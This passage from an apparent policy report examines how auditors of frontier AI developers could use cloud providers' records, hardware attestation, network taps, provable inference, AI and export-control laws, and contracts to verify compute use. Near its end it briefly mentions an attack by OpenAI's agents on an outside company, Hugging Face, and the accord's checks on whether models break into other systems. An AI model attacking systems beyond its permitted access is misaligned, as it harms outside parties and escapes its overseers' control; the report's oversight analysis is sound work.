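Avellar and Grunewald selected methods that could be in use within about a year. They rate auditing as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive, and note that the US doesn't yet have a system for accrediting these auditors. Although the method is called an audit, the cloud company collects the data, calculates the totals and writes the report. They acknowledge that most of their methods require some trust in the exporter or chip owner, who could falsify the documents. An auditor would want to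 recalculate a sample of the totals from the original logs.

The total amount of computing a frontier developer uses wouldn't reveal much on its own. Anthropic, for example, is already known to use an enormous amount. The total becomes useful when an auditor can compare it with a detailed account of what Anthropic did with the chips.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such an account as a way to verify that developers have slowed down. Each developer would keep a database of all its computing, recording each job's chip-hours, chip type, time and who ran it, plus details such as the code, data or model, depending on the type of job. The developer would convert chip-hours on different chips into a common unit and use both AI and people to sort the jobs, mainly into work that makes models more capable and work that doesn't. It would then publish the breakdown,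 perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the work it classed as not improving capabilities. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an example of what a developer might publish if it weren't slowing down. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how far a supplier's existing records could confirm each figure.

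| Use | Share of computing | Could a supplier's records confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% | In part: that large training jobs ran, but not their purpose |
| Serving customers | 19% | In part, from traffic in and out of the cluster |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | No |
| Idle | 7% | Mostly, from power and utilisation |
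| Checking customers' requests for misuse | 4% | No |
| Other research and development | 4% | No |

The supplier can help most with checking the chips reported as idle. In the earlier example, 7% of the cluster would be 7,000 chips. If they were actually running at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A power reading would expose a false claim that they were switched off.

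A provider's records help least with the distinction that matters most to Dean and Larsen, between jobs that make a model safer and jobs that make it more capable. Both can produce the same power readings. The distinction between training and inference is also less useful than it sounds. Dean and Larsen count rollouts, the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, as internal inference. A cloud company could therefore correctly label rollouts as inference while the developer was using them to train a stronger model.

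Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's job in the same way. The auditor has to check that the visible computing follows the claimed breakdown and that no computing is hidden outside it. Only someone with access to the developer's code and staff can check the breakdown. A supplier's records are most valuable in the search for hidden computing. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, considers that search necessary for nearly every proposal to slow AI development. Without it, a developer could use unmonitored chips to do whatever it had promised not to do.

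Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give developers strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all computing, it is accurate enough to tell whether a developer has cut its capabilities work from 66% to 20%, their example, but not to rule out a secret training run. In the earlier example, 6% is about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, again above the EU threshold.

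### Evidence from the hardware itself

Several techniques could give an auditor evidence that depends less on anybody's logs.

With hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about, for example, its identity or the software it has loaded. One use is to check where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans such checks for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. It also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best.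 That may be enough to detect that a chip has left the country, but not to identify the building it is in. Attestation also can't reveal a chip that no server contacts.

Confidential computing goes further by running a job inside a sealed part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator can't see into. The chip can then sign a statement about the job, for example that a given test ran on a given model and produced a given score. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 and some processors from AMD and Intel already had the necessary hardware, but that nobody had fully validated this use in production.

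The statement is only as trustworthy as the chip. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya objects that trusted execution environments depend on every company in the supply chain, and that rival governments are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to keep out foreign spies, let alone spies from the vendors' own governments. This objection is serious for a treaty between the US and China but much weaker for an ordinary audit of Anthropic, because an auditor who suspects Amazon of loose record-keeping needn't also suspect the chip's maker of building in a secret flaw.

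Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that relies on copying network traffic and re-running some of the work. It would operate roughly as follows:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the data moving along the cables and calculate a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The verifier receives the signed fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data.
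3. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a sealed computing facility on the site.
4. The facility runs that part of the work again, checks that the results match and releases only an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand.

Random sampling reduces the number of jobs the verifier has to check. If 5% of the recorded jobs broke the rules, a sample of 100 would have about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of including at least one of them. If only one job in 1,000 did, the verifier would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance. These odds apply only to traffic that passed through a tap, so somebody still has to guard the building and inspect the cables. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a faulty memory chip, and Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

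Cankaya thinks coarser evidence, such as total operations or the split between training and inference, won't be enough to catch covert AI development. That is probably right for his case, where a government and all its companies cheat together. A private auditor would usually face a less capable opponent and could learn a lot from totals. Cankaya's system is still a working draft, and he invites experts to find its mistakes. His targets are for it to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

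A mathematical proof can show which model produced a reply, as an alternative to re-running the model. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that generates such proofs. Anyone with a fingerprint of the model can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the customer or auditor doesn't have to trust the company that runs the machines. An auditor could use these proofs to check that the deployed model is the one that was audited.

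The main obstacle is the extra computing that proofs require. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times the computing used in ordinary operation, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving one reply in 1,000 would therefore add very roughly 7% to 9% to the total computing, which might be acceptable for an audit.

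Compatibility is also a problem, because FlashProve works with a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that all 192 replies from ordinary inference contained at least one word fragment that was not the whole-number model's top choice. A company would have to change how it serves the model or accept a looser check. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plan to use it in Claude.

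| Technique | What it could add | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provisioning audit | Total computing for each customer | Possible within about a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
| Location checks by attestation | Rough location of the chips that reply | Nvidia has software but no start date |
| Confidential computing | Proof that a certain job or test ran | In commercial chips; not fully validated for audits as of 2024 |
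| Current sensors | Warning of training at a site meant only for inference | Laboratory experiment |
| Network taps and partial re-running | Detailed checks of randomly chosen work | Working draft |
| Mathematical proof of a reply | Which model answered | Prototype, at 72 to 94 times the normal computing |

FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed most of these techniques. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install purpose-built hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre that both sides had verified. An auditor working this year would mostly have to rely on bills, logs and power readings.

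### The provider as a witness

Those bills and logs come from companies with their own interests, including Amazon and Google, which own shares in Anthropic. A bill is still fairly good evidence, because Anthropic loses money if Amazon overstates its usage and Amazon loses money if it understates it, so each has a reason to check the figure. This check is weaker under a flat monthly rent, because neither company then has much reason to dispute the hours. It also doesn't cover statements that a provider writes for the auditor. If Amazon told an auditor that it had disclosed every cluster Anthropic used, neither company would lose money by leaving an omission uncorrected. Auditors should therefore give more weight to records that a provider made for its own purposes, before anyone asked for them, than to a letter or summary that it prepared for the audit.

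When the developer and the provider are the same company, as at Google, no outside customer checks the bill. An auditor could still use chip purchases, electricity bills and sales to outside customers, since these all involve another party. Subtracting the chips Google rented out from the total it has gives the number available for its own use. This sets an upper limit on Google's own computing but doesn't provide a breakdown of it.

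A third difficulty is that even an honest, independent provider may see only part of what a developer is doing. Suppose the 100,000 chips in the earlier example belong to four providers, with 25,000 each, and each provider finds 5% of its computing unexplained. Each gap is about 3.9 × 10^24 operations, well under the EU threshold, so no single provider would have reason to worry. Together the gaps come to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

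The auditor can add up the suppliers' figures only if they all cover the same period and use the same units, even though the suppliers may use different chips. Avellar and Grunewald think that cloud companies would need a shared platform for this information, like those that banks use to detect fraud across institutions. The auditor would then have to check whether the chips whose use is unexplained could have been used for the same model. Providers already meter the data entering and leaving their clusters, and Heim and colleagues suggest using those records to see whether machines elsewhere took part in a job.

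Only the developer is sure to know all of its suppliers. An auditor can check the developer's list of suppliers against its payments, since a developer normally has to pay for the chips it rents, and against the commitments in its published accounts. If the payments include a supplier that isn't on the list, none of the other suppliers could have reported the omission.

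## What do AI and export-control laws demand of compute providers?

AI safety laws mostly bind the company that trains a model. Export-control laws apply to some companies that own chips, but their main purpose is to keep advanced chips away from China and other restricted buyers, and the records they require go to government officials. Little in either body of law compels Amazon to give an auditor entry logs or SpaceX to provide power readings.

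### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, often called SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit duty covers those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

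An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. SpaceX owns xAI, so its revenue counts towards xAI's $500 million threshold. Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic in non-voting shares, which presumably doesn't give it control. Being an affiliate only adds a company's revenue to the developer's total and doesn't make the company subject to an audit.

An auditor would have only a weak argument that the Act entitles it to records held by a supplier such as Amazon. The Act says the auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't specify who must grant it, so the clause could be read to cover anyone with relevant material. However, the Act lets a developer protect its trade secrets by restricting note-taking or making the auditor read documents on its premises. It gives suppliers no such protection,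 which suggests that the legislators weren't thinking of suppliers' records. The penalties for a missing audit apply only to large developers. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, so an auditor couldn't take Amazon to court even if the clause did cover it.

It is less clear what Anthropic would risk if Amazon refused to help. The Act penalises a developer that fails to have an audit performed as the law requires. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary material doesn't qualify, and Anthropic could answer that it can't hand over records it doesn't have. Any penalty would be small for Anthropic. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX more than $1 million in rent every 15 minutes at full delivery.

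How much an auditor needs from a compute provider also depends on what the developer promises in its framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", but the developer decides how strong that protection should be. A dispute like the one over whether Anthropic's 2025 security policy covered cloud engineers could therefore arise under Illinois law, though a developer could avoid it by promising less.

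The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to make employees and contractors follow the rules. The Act doesn't define "contractors". If the word includes compute providers, an auditor would have to examine how Anthropic supervises Amazon. The auditor could still do this using only Anthropic's emails, contracts and meeting notes.

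The Act is weaker on undeclared training runs and incidents. It doesn't require anyone to check a developer's count of operations against a supplier's records, although this count determines whether the law covers a model. Incident reporting is in a different part of the Act from the duties the auditor checks. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. The Act doesn't require a compute provider that notices an intrusion to tell the developer or the state. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury or meets another part of the definition.

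A cloud engineer at Amazon could report an incident to the state as a member of the public. But the Act's whistleblower protections bar developers from retaliating against their own safety staff and don't cover retaliation by Amazon against the engineer, though other employment laws might.

Illinois will also collect an annual disclosure statement from each large developer, starting in January 2027. The statement covers the developer's names, offices, contacts and main owners, but not its data centres or suppliers. A private company has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a listed company only has to name owners of at least 50%, so Anthropic no longer has to name Amazon or Google even as shareholders. A list of suppliers would have been easy for the developer to provide, and an auditor could have compared it with the developer's payments.

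One oddly broad provision about these statements lets the state fine "any person" who operates a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement on file. Amazon arguably operates Claude when it serves the model from its own machines. But only developers have to file, so the provision probably creates no duty for Amazon if Anthropic has a current statement on file.

The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it has no equivalent rule about suppliers. Someone who owns a lot of Amazon shares could therefore audit Anthropic, even though a bad report might reduce the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

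The Act's most useful feature for this problem may be a reporting requirement. The auditor must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, and the developer must then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. A careful reader should be able to tell whether the auditor relied entirely on the developer for evidence about a supplier's building, unless the developer redacts that passage.

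The Act's access clause probably gives auditors more access to hardware records when they come from the company under audit than when they come from a supplier. Google holds the entry logs for its own data centres, so an auditor can argue that they are materials Google must provide. The equivalent logs for Anthropic's computing belong to Amazon, Google and SpaceX.

### California and New York leave audits optional

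California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework but not to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, doesn't require audits either, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in both laws. All three states' laws therefore cover roughly the same developers and exclude companies that only rent them chips.

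Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the earlier laws as relying on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. That approach was meant to produce evidence for later laws, which could include evidence on whether suppliers' records are worth having.

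California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider these auditors' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the company they assess. But SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one, and recognition doesn't give auditors the power to demand records.

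The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before they offer, sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can investigate registered auditors and remove them for violations. An auditor must turn down work if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This requirement is broader than the Illinois rule and might cover ties to a compute provider. For example, an auditor of Anthropic that depended on free computing from Amazon might have to explain why this didn't affect its judgement.

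Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bills in Illinois and California, writes that auditors need access to a developer's internal systems. It doesn't mention the developer's suppliers, which suggests that even people campaigning for audits assume one company holds all the evidence.

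The Illinois law may still put some pressure on compute providers. From 2028, several developers will need annual audits, and their auditors are likely to ask the same few cloud companies similar questions. A cloud company may find it easier to prepare one set of answers than to refuse each request. But answering would be a commercial decision, and a cloud company that competes with its customers might decide differently.

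### Federal bills and the White House accord

No federal law requires audits of frontier AI. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in testing run by the Department of Energy. The department could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Like the state laws, the bill is about what the developer has. If Congress passed a law with audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, the state could let developers comply with the federal law instead. A narrow federal definition of access could then become the only one that applies.

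For now the federal government relies on a promise. The pledge that six executives signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, is a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies that develop and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
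2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also has no rules about who qualifies as an auditor, how the auditor should test a company or whether anyone has to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Those standards could cover suppliers' records, but none of the accord's four layers concerns suppliers.

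*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. Meta mostly runs its own data centres, so Zuckerberg had less reason than Anthropic's Dario Amodei to think about what a cloud provider might refuse to show an auditor. This may be reading too much into a single page.

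Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign the accord, as Hindustan Times reports in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Oracle and CoreWeave, which host OpenAI's models, aren't among the six signatories either. An auditor therefore can't cite the accord when asking Amazon or Microsoft for help, though not signing doesn't prove that a company opposes audits.

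Some signatories do run computers for other developers. Google's Sundar Pichai signed, and Google Cloud runs Anthropic's Claude. Elon Musk signed for xAI, whose parent, SpaceX, leases data centres to Anthropic. But each company promised to oversee its own models, so Google can keep its promise in full without letting Anthropic's auditor see the Google Cloud machines that run Claude.

### The EU can question developers

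EU law gives officials much stronger powers over developers than the US accord does. The AI Act uses "provider" to mean a model's developer, so its duties on "providers" of general-purpose models don't apply to a company that only supplies computing power. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

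That documentation includes the training time, the amount of computing used and the measured or estimated energy consumption. The Commission could therefore get a developer's figures for the compute accounting described earlier, but it can't use Article 91 to demand the compute provider's figures.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if the developer's information isn't sufficient or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this, and it can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. These experts therefore have legal authority that a private auditor hired by the developer lacks. But the request goes to the developer and concerns the model, so it wouldn't give them access to an Amazon server hall.

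The Commission gained these powers in August 2026. It can fine a developer that withholds information or access up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine is a more serious threat than a $1 million penalty in Illinois.

Article 55 of the AI Act also requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Anthropic is therefore accountable in the EU for the security of data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and SpaceX. The Commission could ask what evidence Anthropic has that they are secure, and a copy of the supplier's assurances might not be enough. Of the AI laws discussed here, this one probably gives a developer the strongest reason to obtain evidence from its compute providers, although it doesn't oblige the providers to cooperate.

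Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer should state which attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. The chapter also lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as keeping a register of every device and location that stores them, restricting entry to data centres, and inspecting these sites for unauthorised people or devices. A developer that rents its computing power can hardly restrict entry or inspect the sites without the owner's help.

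The register could be especially useful to an auditor, who could compare it with invoices and leases to check for missing sites. But like the list of suppliers, it comes from the developer.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code as developers of their own models, while Meta declined to sign. Signing commits Amazon to protect the weights of its own models, but not to admit an inspector who is checking Anthropic's.

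### American rules for compute providers that never took hold

The US government briefly planned to collect much of the hardware information that auditors lack. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed companies that acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until officials set a different threshold, the requirement applied to clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. The 100,000 chips in the earlier worked example, at 10^15 operations a second each, would just have met that threshold.

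A list like this would have helped officials find undeclared clusters, because they could have compared the locations that SpaceX or Oracle reported with those that a developer declared. A private auditor would still have needed an official to share the list. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any such rule took effect.

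The same order was one basis for a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks were also based on an order Trump had signed in 2021, which the revocation didn't affect, so the government could still revive that part of the rule.

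The KYC rule wouldn't have required reports on OpenAI's or Anthropic's training, because both are American companies and the reports concerned foreign customers. It might still have helped an audit of either company indirectly. To report foreign training runs, Amazon and Microsoft would have needed a procedure for recognising large training runs, and an auditor could have asked them, with OpenAI's or Anthropic's consent, to apply it to that company's training.

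### Export controls follow the chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to the export of advanced chips. Its Data Center Validated End User programme lets approved foreign data centres receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the operators must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. They must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

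This is close to what a frontier AI auditor would want from a compute provider: a current list of chips, regular reports and a right of entry. Ordinary export rules require less. BIS has licence applications and shipping records, but these show how many chips have gone to a customer over time, not how many are in the building now. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

However, the operator makes these commitments to the US government, and a private auditor has no right to see the reports. The commitments also cover only foreign sites. The sites in Texas and West Virginia from which Anthropic is to get computing are in the US, so their chips need no export licence. An inventory also wouldn't show whether a chip had trained an undeclared model or answered customers' questions.

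The rules also leave a gap for rented chips. A Chinese company that can't legally buy an advanced chip may be able to use one in another country through a cloud service, because the chip never reaches China. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate this access as it regulates chip exports. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in September, still treated regulation of cloud access as a future possibility.

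If the bill becomes law, BIS could require cloud companies to check foreign customers or to submit to the compute provisioning audits described earlier. Amazon would then need to produce allocation records that an outsider could verify. These rules would not cover American developers, for the same reason that the KYC proposal would not. But a cloud company that could produce such records for BIS could no longer tell Anthropic's auditor that producing them is impractical.

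Under export law, sellers also can't protect themselves by avoiding information. Nvidia and the companies that build servers with its chips generally aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells the hardware, unless they know the buyer intends to divert the chips. But they must ask questions when they see a warning sign. Cloud companies could have a similar duty. They have good privacy reasons not to look inside a customer's job, so the duty could rely on the billing and power data they already collect, and require questions only when the data didn't fit what the customer had declared.

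### Private auditors for export controls

BIS doesn't have enough staff or modern technology to check all these chips itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this wouldn't fully close the gap even if Congress agreed. They favour methods in which companies do more of the work. For example, in a separate paper, Grunewald and Onni Aarne propose that BIS accredit private auditors to verify compliance with export controls, a system that doesn't exist yet.

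An accredited auditor could inspect a data centre roughly as follows:

1. Before the visit, the company sends its export licence, a list of chips with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the people who will guide the inspection.
2. On arrival, the auditor checks that the guides are the people on the list.
3. The auditor counts the chips and compares a random sample of serial numbers with the records.
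4. The auditor tests whether the equipment works and looks for signs that somebody has tampered with the labels.

The second and fourth steps respond to the staged inspection in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that the non-working servers carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant.

Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would keep them for high-risk exports. Auditors could also direct a member of staff around the building by video, but a dishonest company might stage the scene or generate the images with AI. Another option is to pick a chip at random and require its owner to send it back at short notice. This is hard to fake, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective. A frontier developer might object to removing a chip from a working cluster, though losing one out of 100,000 would hardly slow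 its training.

Private auditors could also check whether sellers had investigated their customers properly. BIS might give these auditors access to the confidential shipping declarations that companies file with the government, which they could use to test a company's account of its chips.

The scheme could get around the problem of consent because BIS could presumably refuse to approve chip exports to a data centre that wouldn't admit an auditor. No public body has comparable leverage over an American data centre that already has its chips, so copying the scheme for frontier AI audits would require a new source of pressure.

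An export auditor would also answer a narrower question than a frontier AI auditor. Confirming that 25,000 working chips are in the right building would complete one line of the inventory that compute accounting depends on, but it wouldn't establish who used the chips or for what. An accredited profession that knew how to inspect data centres would still be useful, because its members would probably be better at spotting fake serial numbers than METR's staff, who know how to read an AI agent's reasoning.

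### The laws compared

The table shows the position in November 2026. "Supplier" means a compute provider that isn't itself the developer.

| Law or proposal | Main target | What can anyone demand from a supplier? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Nothing clearly; the auditor's access clause doesn't specify who must grant access | Enacted; audits from January 2028 |
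| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Nothing for auditors; no audit duty | In force |
| California SB 813 | The state agency and auditors seeking recognition | Nothing; audits stay optional | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Nothing | Enacted; registration from January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Nothing for auditors; no audit duty | Enacted; in effect from January 2027 |
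| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of advanced AI | Nothing; officials would question the developer | Federal bill, introduced September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Developers, which the Act calls "providers" | Nothing directly; officials can ask the developer about its infrastructure | Powers available since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | Developers that sign | Nothing, though some measures need the supplier's help | Voluntary |
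| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Nothing | Voluntary, with no penalties |
| Cluster reporting under Executive Order 14110 | Owners of large clusters | Location and computing power, for officials | Order revoked January 2025 |
| Cloud KYC rule | American cloud companies | Foreign customers' identities and some training runs, for officials | Proposed January 2024; unfinished when the order was revoked |
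| Data Center Validated End User | Approved data centres abroad | Inventory logs, twice-yearly reports and site reviews, for US officials | In operation |
| Remote Access Security Act | Those who give foreign users remote access to controlled chips | Depends on the rules BIS would write | Passed by the House in January 2026 |
| Accredited export auditors | Exporters and owners of exported chips | Inspections and records, if BIS made them a condition | Proposal |

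## Can a contract give the auditor access?

Anthropic's contract with an auditor doesn't oblige Amazon to give the auditor access, because courts don't usually enforce a contract against a company that never signed it. Amazon may even have to refuse, because cloud contracts commonly require the provider to keep its customers' information confidential.

The auditor therefore needs Amazon to be both allowed and obliged to answer its questions. Anthropic can give Amazon permission by waiving its own confidentiality rights, but only Amazon can accept the obligation, and it must do so in a contract.

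### Three ways to bind a provider

The simplest way to give the auditor access is to include an audit right in the developer's contract with the provider. For example, Anthropic's contract with Amazon could let Anthropic inspect Amazon's records and assign (transfer) that right to an auditor of its choice. Many commercial contracts forbid such transfers, so the wording has to allow them. The auditor would get no more access than Anthropic had, and Anthropic could give up the right in a later negotiation.

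A flow-down clause extends an audit right to indirect suppliers by obliging a party to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. Anthropic's contract with Lambda, for example, could require Lambda to get an audit right from whoever leases it the Texas building. Enforcement is slow because each company can enforce the clause only against the one it has a contract with. If the landlord locks the auditor out, the auditor complains to Anthropic, Anthropic to Lambda, and Lambda to the landlord. If any contract in the chain lacks the clause, the companies beyond it have no duty to let the auditor in.

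In a three-party agreement, the developer, the provider and the auditor all sign. Amazon would then owe access directly to the auditor, and Anthropic couldn't waive it alone. The auditor would also owe confidentiality directly to Amazon, which may matter more to Amazon than anything Anthropic promises on the auditor's behalf. The drawback is that Anthropic would have more agreements to negotiate, since it has several suppliers and may change auditors. To reduce that work, Anthropic and each supplier could agree on a standard form once and let every new auditor join by signing a short letter.

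### What European law already puts in cloud contracts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is an example of a law that requires an audit clause. Under the regulation, a "controller" is a company that decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a developer keeps European users' conversations on Amazon's machines, Amazon is usually a processor or a processor's subcontractor.

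Article 28 of the GDPR requires a binding contract between the controller and the processor. The processor must give the controller all the information needed to show compliance with the article, and must allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor it appoints. If the processor brings in a subcontractor to handle the data, it must impose the same data-protection obligations on that company through a flow-down clause.

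Cloud companies mostly meet this duty by hiring their own auditors and sharing the results. The table compares the three largest companies' standard data-protection terms as of 2025.

| | Amazon Web Services | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual audit | Amazon's outside auditors, at least once a year | Microsoft's outside auditors, at least once a year | Google's outside auditors; customers can review their reports |
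| Can the customer send its own auditor? | Only if Amazon agrees to change the usual arrangement | Yes, if the existing reports can't reasonably meet the customer's legal audit requirements | Yes, where privacy law requires it |
| Main conditions | None set in advance | Both sides agree on scope, timing, evidence and fees; an accredited independent firm does the work | Both sides agree on date, scope and duration; Google can reject an unsuitable auditor or a competitor |
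| Who pays for the customer's audit? | Not specified | The customer | Google may charge a fee |
| If the cloud company resists | The customer may end the contract | Microsoft may not use the need for agreement to delay unreasonably | The customer must choose another auditor or do the audit itself |

Amazon's terms are the least useful to an outside auditor. The customer agrees in advance to exercise its audit right by telling Amazon to run its usual audit. If the customer asks for something else and Amazon declines, the remedy is to leave, which is hardly realistic for a company that trains its models there. Microsoft's and Google's terms allow for a visit by an auditor the customer chooses, but the cloud company helps set the scope.

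Article 28 is also limited to personal data. An auditor could use it to ask who can enter a building where users' conversations are stored, and the answer would be useful if the model weights were in the same building. Article 28 wouldn't entitle the auditor to count chips or find out whether a training run took place, because neither concerns how Amazon protects personal data.

Cloud companies can set more demanding terms when they audit their customers. A copy of Microsoft's Customer Agreement (Microsoft, 2023) requires customers to keep records of the Microsoft products they use. Microsoft can have an independent auditor verify compliance, and the customer must promptly provide the information the auditor reasonably requests, along with "visual access to systems running the Products". An AI auditor would want similar information and access from Microsoft.

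### What the filed compute contracts show

Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, so the standard terms are only a starting point. Most of these contracts are secret, but CoreWeave has filed some with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The most informative contract is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which Sam Altman signed in May 2025. Its published text gives OpenAI no general right to audit CoreWeave, but it does let OpenAI test security by probing, scanning and trying to penetrate CoreWeave's systems. OpenAI must give the results to CoreWeave, and most of them become CoreWeave's confidential information. OpenAI may therefore know that a defence failed but be unable to show its auditor the evidence.

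Several other clauses would affect an auditor:

- OpenAI may not transfer its rights to a third party unless the contract expressly permits it, so it probably couldn't assign the testing right to an auditor.
- CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written consent before it discloses OpenAI's confidential information to a third party, except when the law compels disclosure. With consent CoreWeave may talk to an auditor, but it doesn't have to.
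- On reasonable request, CoreWeave must provide information about the security standards it uses. This could produce a description of its controls, but not necessarily proof that they work.
- After a security incident, CoreWeave must cooperate fully with OpenAI's investigation and preserve all related records.

The duty to preserve records is valuable, but its scope depends on how the contract defines an incident. The definition covers the loss or exposure of confidential information and break-ins at subcontractors' facilities. An attack by OpenAI's agents on an outside company, like the one on Hugging Face, might not count unless it also exposed OpenAI's or CoreWeave's confidential information.

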